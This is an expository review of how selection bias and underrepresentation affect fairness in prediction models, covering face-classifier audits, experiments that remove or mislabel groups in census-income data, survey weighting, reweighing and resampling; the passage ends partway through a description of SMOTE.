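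Developers of medical models often know only some of the reasons why patients appear in a dataset. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) calculate how badly a model could then perform in the wider population. They reweight the data for the known factors, such as income. For a factor whose distribution in the population is unknown, such as disability, they assume the worst case. If a certain combination of inputs and outcome describes 20 percent of disabled patients in the data and 5 percent of the others, they weight it as if everyone were disabled. They choose the worst case separately for each combination, so the result can be too pessimistic but shouldn't be too optimistic.

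They tested the method on health records from the All of Us Research Program, a US biobank, after removing some kinds of participants. The calculated limit held in 97 percent of the tests, compared with 82 percent for the best alternative. They also trained models on data from a single US hospital and used the biobank to stand in for the wider population. For models predicting high blood pressure and diabetes, the limit was close to actual performance, while the alternatives overestimated it.

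The limit describes average performance over the whole population, so it could look acceptable while the model does badly for a small group. The method also assumes that a person's outcome has no further effect on selection once the selection factors are known. If the model predicts income, a survey that some people refuse because their incomes are high would violate this assumption.

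## Whether underrepresentation makes predictions unfair: the experiments

People often explain an unfair model by pointing to who is missing from its training data. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The training sample underrepresents a group.
2. The group's small share of the sample makes the model worse for that group.
3. A model that is worse for a group treats that group unfairly.

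Anyone with population figures can check the first premise. The second is a claim about how models learn, so researchers can test it by changing a group's share of the training data and retraining the model. The third is partly a moral claim, but experiments are also relevant, because a model can get worse for a group by one measure while getting better by another.

### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The table gives the share of faces that each program got wrong:

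| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Photo quality doesn't seem to explain this. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa. The photographs there were consistent, and the members of parliament included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. The programs still misclassified 24 to 36 percent of the darker-skinned women, but at most 1.6 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

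None of the companies said what data they had trained on, so Buolamwini and Gebru examined two public face collections that researchers use for testing. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one, called IJB-A, and 86.2 percent of the other, called Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 and 7.4 percent, respectively. It's reasonable to guess that the companies' own data looked similar, but the first premise remains unconfirmed for these three programs. The audit didn't test the second premise, because nobody varied a group's share of the training data and measured the effect.

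### What happened after the audit

The companies' response comes closer to a test. In June 2018 Microsoft announced an update that cut error rates by up to 20 times for darker-skinned people and by nine times for women. When researchers repeated the audit that August, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent, Face++'s from 34.5 to 4.1 percent and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 percent. (IBM reported 3.5 percent on a similar set of photographs, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent.) Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for darker-skinned women.

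More diverse training data probably accounts for much of the improvement. But Microsoft said it had also improved the classifier itself, besides expanding and revising its training and benchmark datasets and starting new data collection focused on skin tone, gender and age. Only Microsoft could have tested the effect of the data separately, by training the old classifier on the new data.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to the photographs in the audit. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) notes that companies may have since trained on the *Gender Shades* portraits. By then, Amazon's program correctly classified at least 96.7 percent of each group in those portraits. On MORPH, a separate collection of faces, it misclassified 7.1 percent of African-American women and 0.5 percent of white men. Microsoft's program misclassified about half as many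 of the African-American women.

Other audits also found that the gaps remained. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on several tasks, and with few exceptions all three did worst on darker-skinned and female faces. Clarifai had the largest gaps in gender classification, and nobody had publicly audited its gender classifier before. *Two-Face* (2021) used both ordinary and digitally altered photographs. Microsoft's program was the most accurate overall, but it was always least accurate for Black women.

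It's less clear what was missing from the training data. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) digitally changed the skin type in photographs and concluded that skin type did not cause the accuracy gap. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair. But lip and eye makeup strongly predicted a "female" label. If these findings are right, a company could add thousands of dark-skinned faces to its training data and its classifier could still do badly on women who don't wear makeup.

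A more recent test suggests that facial expression also affects accuracy. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran three freely available classifiers on AI-generated faces. One of them, DeepFace, labelled 68.7 percent of the "happy" women as women but only 11.3 percent of the "unhappy" ones, while its accuracy on men was at least 98.5 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for real people, because the labels were checked against the gender in the prompt and the generator may have drawn unhappy women with ambiguous faces.

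Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy either. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center study in which researchers trained each model on equal numbers of women and men. Every model was still at least somewhat more accurate for one gender.

### Removing women from the census-income data

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested the second premise. They took seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, and randomly removed 0, 20, 80 or 100 percent of the disadvantaged group from the training records. They left the test records unchanged, so a model trained without any women still had to make predictions about women. They repeated each setting ten times. The models for tables didn't have the protected attribute as an input, and none of the models had a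 fairness constraint.

When Ceccon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data with all the women included, it correctly identified 61 percent of high-earning men and 53 percent of high-earning women, a gap of 8 percentage points. After they removed 80 percent of the women from the training data, it still identified 53 percent of high-earning women, and the gap was 9 points. The true positive rate for women dropped only when they removed every woman. It fell to 41 percent, and the gap rose to 21 points. For a random forest, the gap was 10 points with all the women included, 12 with 80 percent of them removed and 30 with all of them removed.

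An 80 percent cut still leaves many women in the training data. The published base rates match the version of the dataset without missing values, which has about 14,700 women. Ceccon and colleagues used 80 percent of the records for training, or about 11,750 women, so the cut leaves about 2,350, of whom about 270 have the high-income label. (Their formula, read literally, cuts women's share of the sample by 80 percent instead of the number of women, which would leave about 1,700.) Women go from 32 percent of the training data to about 9 percent, but 2,350 records are plenty for a simple model like logistic regression, especially when most of what it learns from men also applies to women. The result shows that a small share can be harmless when the count is still in the thousands, but not how far below 2,350 the count must fall before the harm begins.

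Losing the last fifth of the women may do so much more damage than losing the first four-fifths because of how the Adult data records marriage. Ceccon and colleagues kept the column that labels people as "husband" or "wife". Wives are about 15 percent of the women in the file but nearly two-thirds of the women with the high-income label. After an 80 percent cut, the training data still contains around 340 wives, enough for a model to learn that almost half of them have the label. After a complete cut, the training data contains no wives, and the coefficient for "husband" can absorb much of the effect of being married. The model would then give wives scores that are too low. This explanation is an inference.

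The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for each dataset. The models are logistic regression for the tabular datasets and neural networks for the image datasets. The columns on labels and proxies come from the experiments described below.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No change | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped | Proxy strength |
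|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, African-American defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime by community, non-white | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment (Folktables), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, people up to 25 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
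| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing a whole group significantly widened the gap in only two rows, women in the Adult data and women in the chest X-rays. For unmarried people in the Adult data, it narrowed the gap from 36 points to 29. Only 7 percent of unmarried people have the high-income label, compared with 45 percent of married people. A model trained without unmarried people can't learn how rare the label is among them, so it probably predicts high incomes for more of them. It does correctly identify more of the high earners among them (37 percent instead of 29).

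These results are strong evidence against the second premise, at least for tables of this kind. But the untouched test records are random samples of the original datasets, so the Adult test records have the same shortage of wives as the rest of the file.

### Wrong labels and proxies

In another experiment, Ceccon and colleagues kept everyone in the training data but recorded some of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives. Flipping the labels of 20 percent of high-earning women in the Adult data, about 270 records, widened the gap from 8 points to 21. Removing every woman, about 11,750 records, widened it by the same amount. When all the high-earning women in the training data were mislabelled, the model identified only 5 percent of high-earning women.

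Wrong labels do so much damage because they change the rate that the model learns. If women with certain inputs have a true chance p of a high income, and a fraction f of the high earners have the wrong label, the training data shows a chance of p × (1 − f). The model predicts a high income when this is above one-half, so the true chance has to satisfy

p > 1 / (2 × (1 − f))

When f is 20 percent, a woman needs a true chance above 62.5 percent to get a positive prediction, while a man still needs 50 percent. When f is 50 percent or more, no woman can get a positive prediction.

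This calculation assumes that the model can tell women from men. The sex column was not among its inputs, but the model can infer sex from other columns. To measure how much those columns reveal, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's group. The proxy strength in the table is the chance that this second model correctly ranks a random pair of people, one from each group, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Adult data it is 0.93 for sex. For chest X-rays it rounds to 1, since a neural network can tell a patient's sex from the image almost every time.

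Wrong labels mostly hurt the group they belong to when proxies are strong, but when proxies are weak, the model can't separate the groups, so the other group is hurt too. Flipping all the labels in the COMPAS data cut the true positive rate (where "positive" means not reoffending) from 68 to 7 percent for African-American defendants and from 85 to 22 percent for white defendants. The gap between the groups shrank by 2 points, even though the model became nearly useless for both. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, gave nobody in either group a favourable prediction, so the gap was zero.

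The experiments support this account of proxies. Flipped labels widened the gap less and less as Ceccon and colleagues removed the Adult columns most closely related to sex, one at a time.

The paper's most surprising claim is that a group can be better off left out of the training data than included with bad labels. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When 20 percent of a group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight rows, but most of these differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions. For women in the Adult data, the two options are about equally bad. The difference is clearest for unmarried people. Leaving them out narrowed the gap by 13 points, but it narrowed the gap by 7 points even when the labels were right.

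Ceccon and colleagues urge people not to treat their findings as an excuse for neglecting inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled records from a disadvantaged group for testing before using them for training. That seems right, since a test set with the same wrong labels as the training data would not reveal the problem.

### Training samples with only a few women

Zhioua and colleagues tested samples that included only a handful of women instead of 2,350. They kept the training sample at 1,000 records and varied the groups' shares, using very small steps below 2 percent and above 98 percent. When women make up 1 percent of the sample, it contains ten women.

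The further a sample's mix was from the population's, the more the gap between groups changed, but the gap could grow or shrink. In versions of the data where 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women had the positive outcome, the gap was smaller on most measures for the most lopsided samples than for balanced ones. In versions where men and women had the positive outcome equally often, the most lopsided samples gave larger gaps.

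The size of the training sample mattered in a similar way. Small samples changed the measured gap by as much as 38 points in the version with rates of 90 and 10 percent, but hardly changed it when the rates were equal.

A shortage of women in the training data can shrink the gap in true positive rates between men and women. In an extreme case, sex is the only input, and 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women have the positive outcome. Suppose a model needs strong evidence before it treats the sexes differently. If it is trained on 998 men and two women, it has almost no evidence that women are different, so it predicts the positive outcome for everybody. Its true positive rate is 100 percent for both sexes, which leaves no gap. If it is trained on 500 men and 500 women, it predicts the positive outcome for every man and no woman, and the gap is 100 points. Real models have other inputs,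 so the change is usually smaller.

Zhioua and colleagues conclude that when a population has large disparities, small or lopsided training samples lead people to underestimate discrimination. This wording can mislead, because they tested their models on population-sized test sets, so a small gap there is a real property of the model that has it. But you can't tell from that gap how large it would become if someone trained the same kind of model on more data. A company that trains a prototype on a few hundred records and finds it fair could still end up with an unfair final version after training on a million.

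They also found that measures combining both kinds of error, such as the overall error rate, changed less with the size and mix of the sample than the true positive rate did. They recommend such measures when data is scarce. This is a sensible way to get a stable number, but an overall error rate can hide missed high earners, as it does for women in the Adult data.

### When a worse model is an unfair one

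The example with two women is awkward for the third premise, because whether more data made the model better for women depends on the measure. The model trained on almost no women misclassifies 90 percent of them but satisfies equal opportunity. The model trained on equal numbers of women and men classifies 90 percent of women correctly, but its true positive rate for women falls to zero, so it never gives a positive prediction to the women who deserve one.

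Which answer matters depends on what people use the predictions for. If a positive prediction brings a job interview, the women with the positive outcome were better off under the inaccurate model. If it brings a loan, and most of the women who get one can't repay it, they might have been better off without the loan.

The third premise is better supported for face classifiers. Nobody benefits when a program mislabels their face, and there is no underlying difference in income or repayment for the model to reflect. If the error rate is 35 percent for one group and less than 1 percent for another, the first group gets worse service. This may be part of why *Gender Shades* convinced so many people, and it's also a reason to be careful about applying its lesson to lending or hiring.

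A different problem appears in the COMPAS results, where a support vector classifier that rejects everyone has no gap but is worse for both groups than the model it replaced. Someone who judged fairness by the gap alone would prefer it. So a model can stay fair by the usual measures, or even become fairer, while getting worse for a group and helping nobody.

Scarce data can even lower one group's errors. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows this for a planner who picks a compromise between two groups and then has to estimate it from a limited sample. In the earlier example, the ideal threshold is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. If the planner wants 0.4 but an unlucky sample gives 0.38, group B has fewer errors than intended and group A has more. Too little data therefore harms at least one group, but not necessarily the one with fewer records.

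### Whether the studies conflict

*Gender Shades* and the experiments on tabular data probably don't conflict, even though their results seem opposed, because they concern different kinds of people missing from the data.

When Ceccon and colleagues removed women at random, the share of high earners among the remaining women stayed the same. Flipping labels lowered that share and did much more harm.

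Zhioua and colleagues found the same contrast when they added people. Starting from 100 men and two women in Dutch census data, they added women at random until there were 100 of each. The gap grew by every measure except one. When they added only women with the positive outcome, the gap shrank. The final number of women was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference.

The odds formula for outcome-dependent selection shows how the effect of missing people compares with that of wrong labels. Removing some high-earning women multiplies the learned odds by the fraction who remain. If 20 percent of high-earning women are mislabelled as low earners, women need a true chance of 62.5 percent, or odds of 5 to 3, to get a positive prediction. Removing high-earning women until three-fifths remain would produce the same cutoff. In general, removing a fraction 2f of a group's positives moves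 the cutoff as far as mislabelling a fraction f of them, provided the model can tell the groups apart.

If this carries over to the Adult experiment, losing 40 percent of the high-earning women (about 530 people) would widen the gap to roughly 21 points, while losing 80 percent of all women at random (about 9,400 people) leaves it at 9. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a result Ceccon and colleagues report, but it would be easy to test.

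Face classification fits the same pattern. Zhioua and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work, that more data from a minority helps when the protected attribute is part of what the model predicts, as in face analysis. They argue that in tasks like lending, more data from the same biased source strengthens the link between group and outcome. Their distinction can be extended to how the data were selected. In a gender classifier, "woman" is both a group and an outcome, so a shortage of darker-skinned women is a shortage of one outcome among darker-skinned people. This is outcome-dependent selection, the harmful kind, even if whoever collected the photographs chose at random among the women.

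In the IJB-A collection, darker-skinned men outnumber darker-skinned women by 3.6 to 1. If a darker-skinned face is equally likely to be a man's or a woman's, a model trained on such a collection would give it only a 22 percent chance of being a woman's. Face++ shows a similar pattern. It misclassified 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women but only 0.7 percent of darker-skinned men, so nearly all its mistakes on darker-skinned people were women classified as men. A general lack of darker-skinned faces in the training data should have increased the errors on men as well.

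This can't be the whole explanation. Lighter-skinned men also outnumber lighter-skinned women in IJB-A, by 2.9 to 1, which would give an ambiguous lighter-skinned face a 25 percent chance of being labeled female. That is too close to the 22 percent for darker-skinned faces to account for the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women. More of the darker-skinned women's faces must have been ambiguous to the programs, perhaps because the programs relied on makeup or on face shapes that were common in their training data. Microsoft's and IBM's programs also had higher error rates for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men, as one would expect if there were also too few dark-skinned faces overall.

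Neural networks for images may also depend more on a group's own examples than simple models for tabular data do. *FairSplit* (2026) reports an experiment on face photographs in which one group made up 5 percent of the training data. An ordinary model had a 42-point gap in true positive rates. Some of that gap would probably exist with balanced data too, so the group's small share probably doesn't explain all of it. A training method designed to reduce such gaps cut it to 2 points on the same data, so a large gap was avoidable even with the small share.

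### Census records as examples in a prompt

Large language models can predict incomes without further training, as *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) shows. The researcher gives the model a few Adult records written as text, each with its correct answer, and asks whether the person in a new record earns more than $50,000. The examples in the prompt serve as a tiny training sample, so the researcher has to choose which people to include.

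Studies that compare random examples with "balanced" ones define "balanced" differently. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which uses models built for tables, it means equal numbers from each group. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), it means equal numbers from every combination of group and outcome. The second study compares Black and white people in the Adult data and uses up to eight examples. Fewer than one in ten random sets of eight would contain a Black person with a high income, while every balanced set of eight contains two. Balancing raises the share of Black people from about 10 percent to 50 percent, and the share of high earners among them from 12 percent to 50 percent.

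If predictions become fairer with such a set, either change could be the reason, though the experiments on ordinary models suggest the second is more likely. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) is better designed to distinguish them, because it tracks the minority's share of the examples and the share of each outcome separately.

A language model has also learned from a great deal of text about men, women, race and money before it receives the prompt. Eight records add very little to that text, so their mix may matter less than the mix in a training sample would. The 2026 study includes a condition with no examples, which is the right baseline for testing this.

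## Reweighting and resampling the training data

Someone with a skewed training sample can give some records more weight than others, or can copy, delete or invent records before training a model. People do this with two aims. One is to make the sample match the target population, so that the model learns the rates that hold there. The other is to make group and outcome independent, so that women and men in the training data have high incomes equally often, even if they don't in the population. Both are called "reweighting", but they usually require different weights.

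### Weights that restore the population

Suppose person i enters the sample with probability sᵢ. The importance weight of their record is 1/sᵢ, so a person who had a one-in-three chance of inclusion counts three times, once for themselves and twice for similar people who are missing. Write Sᵢ = 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not, and Jᵢ for a rule's loss on them. The weighted total loss is

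Σ Sᵢ × Jᵢ / sᵢ

Only Sᵢ is random, and its average over repeated samples is sᵢ. Each term therefore averages sᵢ × Jᵢ / sᵢ = Jᵢ, and the sum averages to the total loss over the population. Dividing by the population size gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It requires no assumption about how income depends on the inputs.

The argument holds for a rule fixed in advance. An algorithm picks its rule because it did well on these records, so the weighted loss on them will usually be too low, just as it is without weights. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, deal with this by training on random parts of the sample and measuring errors on the records left out. They then subtract the average error from later predictions. This makes a predicted total, such as the number of high earners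 in a country, right on average, but it doesn't guarantee the right prediction for any one person.

In the earlier example, the sample kept only one in three high-earning women, so 38 high earners and 886 low earners remained out of every 1,000 women. If each remaining high earner gets a weight of 3, the 38 count as 114, and the base rate for women rises from 4.1 percent back to 11.4 percent. Among women whose true chance of a high income is 60 percent, the sample has 20 high earners for every 40 low earners. Weighting changes that ratio to 60 for every 40, so a flexible model learns a 60 percent chance instead of 33 percent.

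The test records need the same weights. Without them, the model trained on the reduced sample looked more accurate than the correct one, at 96.3 percent versus 94.2 percent. Counting each high-earning woman in the test records three times gives the true figures, 90.2 and 92.2 percent.

Importance weights can also correct a shared rule that is skewed towards an overrepresented group. In the example with one threshold for two groups, group B was 60 percent of the population but 40 percent of the sample, which moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. Weighting B by 1.5 and A by 0.67 moves it back to 0.3.

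Reweighting does not always help. If selection depends only on inputs that the model uses, a flexible enough model learns the correct probabilities without weights, and adding them only makes its estimates noisier. A model so flexible that it fits every training record perfectly has zero loss under any weights, so the weights may hardly affect it.

### Unknown and zero chances of selection

Survey designers know each household's chance of selection, but they have to estimate the chance that someone will answer. Raking, which the Census Bureau uses, corrects for differences in age or state, but not for people who refuse because of their income.

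An outside figure can sometimes supply the right weight. Suppose tax records show that 11.4 percent of women have high incomes, while the sample shows 4.1 percent. The odds are 0.129 in the population and 0.043 in the sample, so high-earning women in the sample need a weight of 3, the ratio of the two. This assumes that, among women, only income affected who answered. A weight that is too low corrects only part of the error. With a weight of 2, the model learns a 50 percent chance of high income for women whose true chance is 60 percent.

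Weights can't replace people who had no chance of being sampled, and many of the missing wives in the Adult dataset may be in that position. Giving each of the 2,331 wives in the file a weight of about 6.8 would produce the expected 80 wives for every 100 husbands and raise the share of women with the high-income label from 10.9 to about 28 percent. But if the income filter removed every wife whom the tax model didn't list as head of her household's return, a small and perhaps unusual set of wives would be representing about 13,000 others. Measuring how unusual those 2,331 wives are would require new records.

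### What weighting costs in precision

A record with a weight of 100 carries no more information than one with a weight of 1, but it has 100 times the influence. Survey statisticians estimate the resulting loss of precision with a formula by Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision, as long as the weights are unrelated to the thing being estimated. For the 924 women above, it is 1,000² / 1,228, or 814, a small loss. For 990 records with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of 100, it is 39, because the ten records make up about half of the weighted sample.

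The loss can be much larger for the people who matter most than the overall figure suggests. The true positive rate for women depends only on high-earning women, and there are still only 38 of them, so the rate's margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with all 114.

One remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes estimates more stable but introduces a small bias. The bias isn't always small, though. Capping the ten weights of 100 at 20 raises the effective sample size from 39 to 284, but those ten people's share of the weighted sample falls from 50 to 17 percent. If they belong to a group that surveys find hard to reach, the cap undoes much of the correction for that group.

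### How researchers use survey weights

Oh and colleagues reviewed methods for training and testing models on health survey data. In their searches, most machine-learning studies that used survey data ignored the survey's design, including its weights. They give no percentage, but they cite earlier audits of health research that found the same.

Research on income prediction looks similar. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) and *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* both use American Community Survey records from California without the survey weights. Both acknowledge that, as a result, their findings describe the records and may not describe Californians. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removes the weight column from the Adult dataset because its meaning is "not very clear". *Variable-Based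 Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) defines the column correctly but lists it as an ordinary numeric variable alongside age.

To show the effect of weighting, Oh and colleagues predicted diabetes using a US health survey that deliberately includes extra older people. In the raw records, 14.9 percent of adults have diabetes, compared with 12.1 percent after weighting. They measured a logistic regression by its AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. The same model scored 0.743 on the raw records and 0.775 with weights, probably because age was one of only two inputs and separates people less well in a sample where so many are old.

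Weighting the training data mattered less than weighting the test results. A stronger model scored 0.830 with weighted training and 0.809 without, both measured with weights, but the margins of error overlapped. In another experiment, with repeated splits of the data, weighted training did slightly worse. The paper recommends weighting the test results first if a researcher can make only one change, and the evidence supports that.

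They also warn that an unweighted fairness assessment can make a model look equitable when it isn't, but they don't test this on their own data. Weighting changes a group's true and false positive rates only if weights differ within the group, for example by age or state. Including extra members of a minority in a survey isn't enough to cause the problem, because everyone in that group would then have the same weight.

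Records in the American Community Survey represent different numbers of people, and *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Ceross and Zhu predicted employment in 29 states and compared a regularly retrained model with the original model left unchanged. When every record counted equally, retraining narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by an average of 0.69 percentage points. When each record counted for the number of people it represents, retraining widened the gap by 0.53 points. The predictions were identical in both calculations. The false positive rate for Black people rose either way, so even the narrower gap was no improvement for them. Ceross and Zhu limited the number of records they used, so neither figure is a national estimate.

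Overall accuracy is even more sensitive to the makeup of the sample than gaps between groups are. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tests programs that guess people's race from their names, using a sample of voters that overrepresents minorities. Rethnicity was right for 73.7 percent of the sample and predictrace for 63.5 percent. After reweighting to match the US population, predictrace was ahead, 80.5 percent to 70.4 percent, because it does well on white people's names and most Americans are white. The weighted figures are correct for the whole population, but someone who chose a program by them alone would pick the one that does worse for minorities, so matching the sample to the population doesn't guarantee fairness.

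### Choosing a representative subsample

Another way to match a population is to delete the records that make a sample unrepresentative. Hauptmann and Kramer (2026), in *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling*, start with a biased sample that contains the outcome and a representative one that doesn't. They train a classifier to tell which sample a record came from, delete the records it most confidently assigns to the biased sample, and repeat until the classifier does no better than guessing. Their new version of the method gives less weight to the inputs that differ most between the samples, so it usually deletes fewer records.

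One test of these corrections used income records from the American Community Survey, with 90 percent of the high earners removed from one half of the training data. A model trained on the biased half without correction had an AUROC of 0.838. The subsampling methods gave between 0.833 and 0.837, and two common weighting methods gave 0.820 and 0.831. A model trained on unbiased data scored 0.866. None of the corrections improved on the uncorrected model, though the differences between methods were small.

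This failure isn't surprising, because Hauptmann and Kramer removed people based on their incomes, while the methods could compare only the other columns. The methods could detect that the biased half had too few people in well-paid occupations, but not that it had too few high earners within each occupation. Also, only about 105 of more than 1,000 high earners remained in the biased half, and no weighting can restore the lost information.

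AUROC is also a poor test of such a correction because it depends only on the order of the scores. Removing nine in ten high earners at random divides everyone's predicted odds of a high income by ten, which changes the scores but not their order. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the methods improved the scores themselves, which matter to a lender with a fixed cutoff.

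### Making group and outcome independent

Kamiran and Calders designed their method, reweighing, for the other aim. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011), they give each record the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is how common it would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it is in the data. For high-earning women in the Adult dataset, dividing 0.332 × 0.239 by 0.036 gives a weight of 2.19.

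| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with high incomes | 1,769 | 2.19 | 3,874 |
| Other women | 14,423 | 0.85 | 12,318 |
| Men with high incomes | 9,918 | 0.79 | 7,813 |
| Other men | 22,732 | 1.09 | 24,837 |

After weighting, the share with high incomes is 23.9 percent for both women and men. Women still make up only a third of the data, so reweighing does not correct their underrepresentation.

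Reweighing deliberately creates the kind of distortion that importance weights are meant to remove. The effect of these weights on what a model learns follows from the odds formula for outcome-dependent selection. Among women, high earners count 2.19/0.85 times as much as low earners, which multiplies the learned odds of high income by 2.56. For men the factor is 0.72. If the model can tell the sexes apart, it gives a woman a positive prediction when her true chance of high income is above 28 percent, and a man when his is above 58 percent.

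In the sample that lost two-thirds of its high-earning women, importance weighting counts each remaining one three times as much as a low-earning woman, which restores the true share of high earners among women, 11.4 percent. Reweighing counts her about seven times as much, because it raises that share to the overall rate in the sample, 22.9 percent.

The two methods agree when both groups have the same true base rate and selection caused the whole gap, as in Blum and Stangl's model. Reweighing then correctly makes the groups' rates equal, but it sets both to the sample's overall rate, which is slightly too low.

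### Whether to alter a faithful sample

Kamiran and Calders describe three situations in which they think reweighing makes sense. In two of them, the labels are wrong or reflect prejudice. An employment bureau's records show whom companies hired, and the companies favoured white men for senior posts. In a hospital survey, one interviewer records anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region seem more anxious. In both cases, equal rates across groups may be closer to what a model should learn than the recorded rates.

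Kamiran and Calders's third case is a bank that uses ethnicity as a stand-in for something it can't observe, such as whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage. The labels are correct, and removing the pattern would make the model less accurate, but they argue that the law can still forbid using ethnicity this way. They point to a 2011 European court ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less, even though men have more accidents.

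There are good arguments against reweighing. When the recorded gap is real, the method produces deliberately inaccurate scores. A woman with a 28 percent chance of repaying a loan gets a score of 50 percent, and if she borrows and defaults, she bears much of the cost. The method is also designed to remove the entire gap, including any part that comes from differences in hours worked or experience.

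Most of the recorded income gap between men and women in the Adult data comes from wives missing from the sample, so the natural correction is to give the remaining wives more weight. That would leave the high-income rate at 48 percent for wives and 5 percent for other women. Reweighing instead raises these rates to about 70 and 12 percent, so the model learns rates that are too high for both groups.

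Accuracy usually falls too. Kamiran and Calders prove that closing the gap in positive predictions by one point lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by at least a fraction of a point equal to the smaller group's share of the data. For the Adult dataset, closing the full gap of 19.45 points would lower accuracy by at least 6.4 points, or 8.6 if the total number of positive predictions has to stay the same. Real classifiers can close the gap with a smaller drop in accuracy by changing uncertain predictions. If the labels are unfair, lower accuracy on them doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse.

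Reweighing needs more justification than the gap itself, and it is easiest to defend when there is independent evidence that wrong labels or skewed selection caused the gap, or when the law requires equal treatment regardless of the cause.

### Why the gap can survive reweighing

Reweighing makes the labels in the training data independent of group, but people care about the predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) points out that the method assumes the predictions will also be independent of group. They may not be, because a classifier turns scores into yes-or-no answers.

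In the earlier example of 1,000 women, 880 have a true chance of 4 percent, 100 have 60 percent and 20 have 90 percent. Multiplying the odds by 2.56 changes these to about 10, 79 and 96 percent. The same 120 women still get a positive prediction, because reweighing helps a woman only if her true chance is between 28 and 50 percent, and nobody in the example is in that range.

A model without the sex column can apply the new weights only through proxies for sex, though these are strong in the Adult data. Kamiran and Calders prefer such models because they worry that using sex at prediction time amounts to "reverse discrimination".

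### Copying and deleting records

Some learning algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also offer methods that resample the data instead. Uniform sampling draws records at random, with repeats, until each combination of group and outcome has its weighted count. For the Adult dataset, it draws 3,874 records from the 1,769 high-earning women and 7,813 from the 9,918 high-earning men.

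Preferential sampling instead changes the records near the classifier's cutoff. It ranks everyone by their estimated chance of a high income, then duplicates the lowest-ranked high-earning women and deletes the highest-ranked low-earning ones. It does the opposite for men. With a decision tree on the Adult data, this cut the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 percent. Predicting a low income for everyone has no gap and is right 76 percent of the time. Reweighing and uniform sampling kept accuracy high but closed less of the gap.

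Preferential sampling works, but it makes the model overconfident about the women whose incomes are hardest to predict. It removes low-income women with promising records near the cutoff, so the training data understates how often women with such records have low incomes.

Copying records adds no information. If a decision tree creates a branch that fits one woman, five copies of her record make that branch look well supported. Deletion discards information, often a lot of it. Giving women in the Adult data the same high-income rate as men by deletion alone would require removing about 10,400 of the 14,400 low-earning women. Women's share of the file would then fall from 33 to 15 percent, leaving them seriously underrepresented.

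### Synthetic records

SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates new records instead of copying old ones. It picks a record x from the rarer outcome, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x′ with the same outcome, and places a new record at a random point between them:

new record = x + λ × (x′ − x), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

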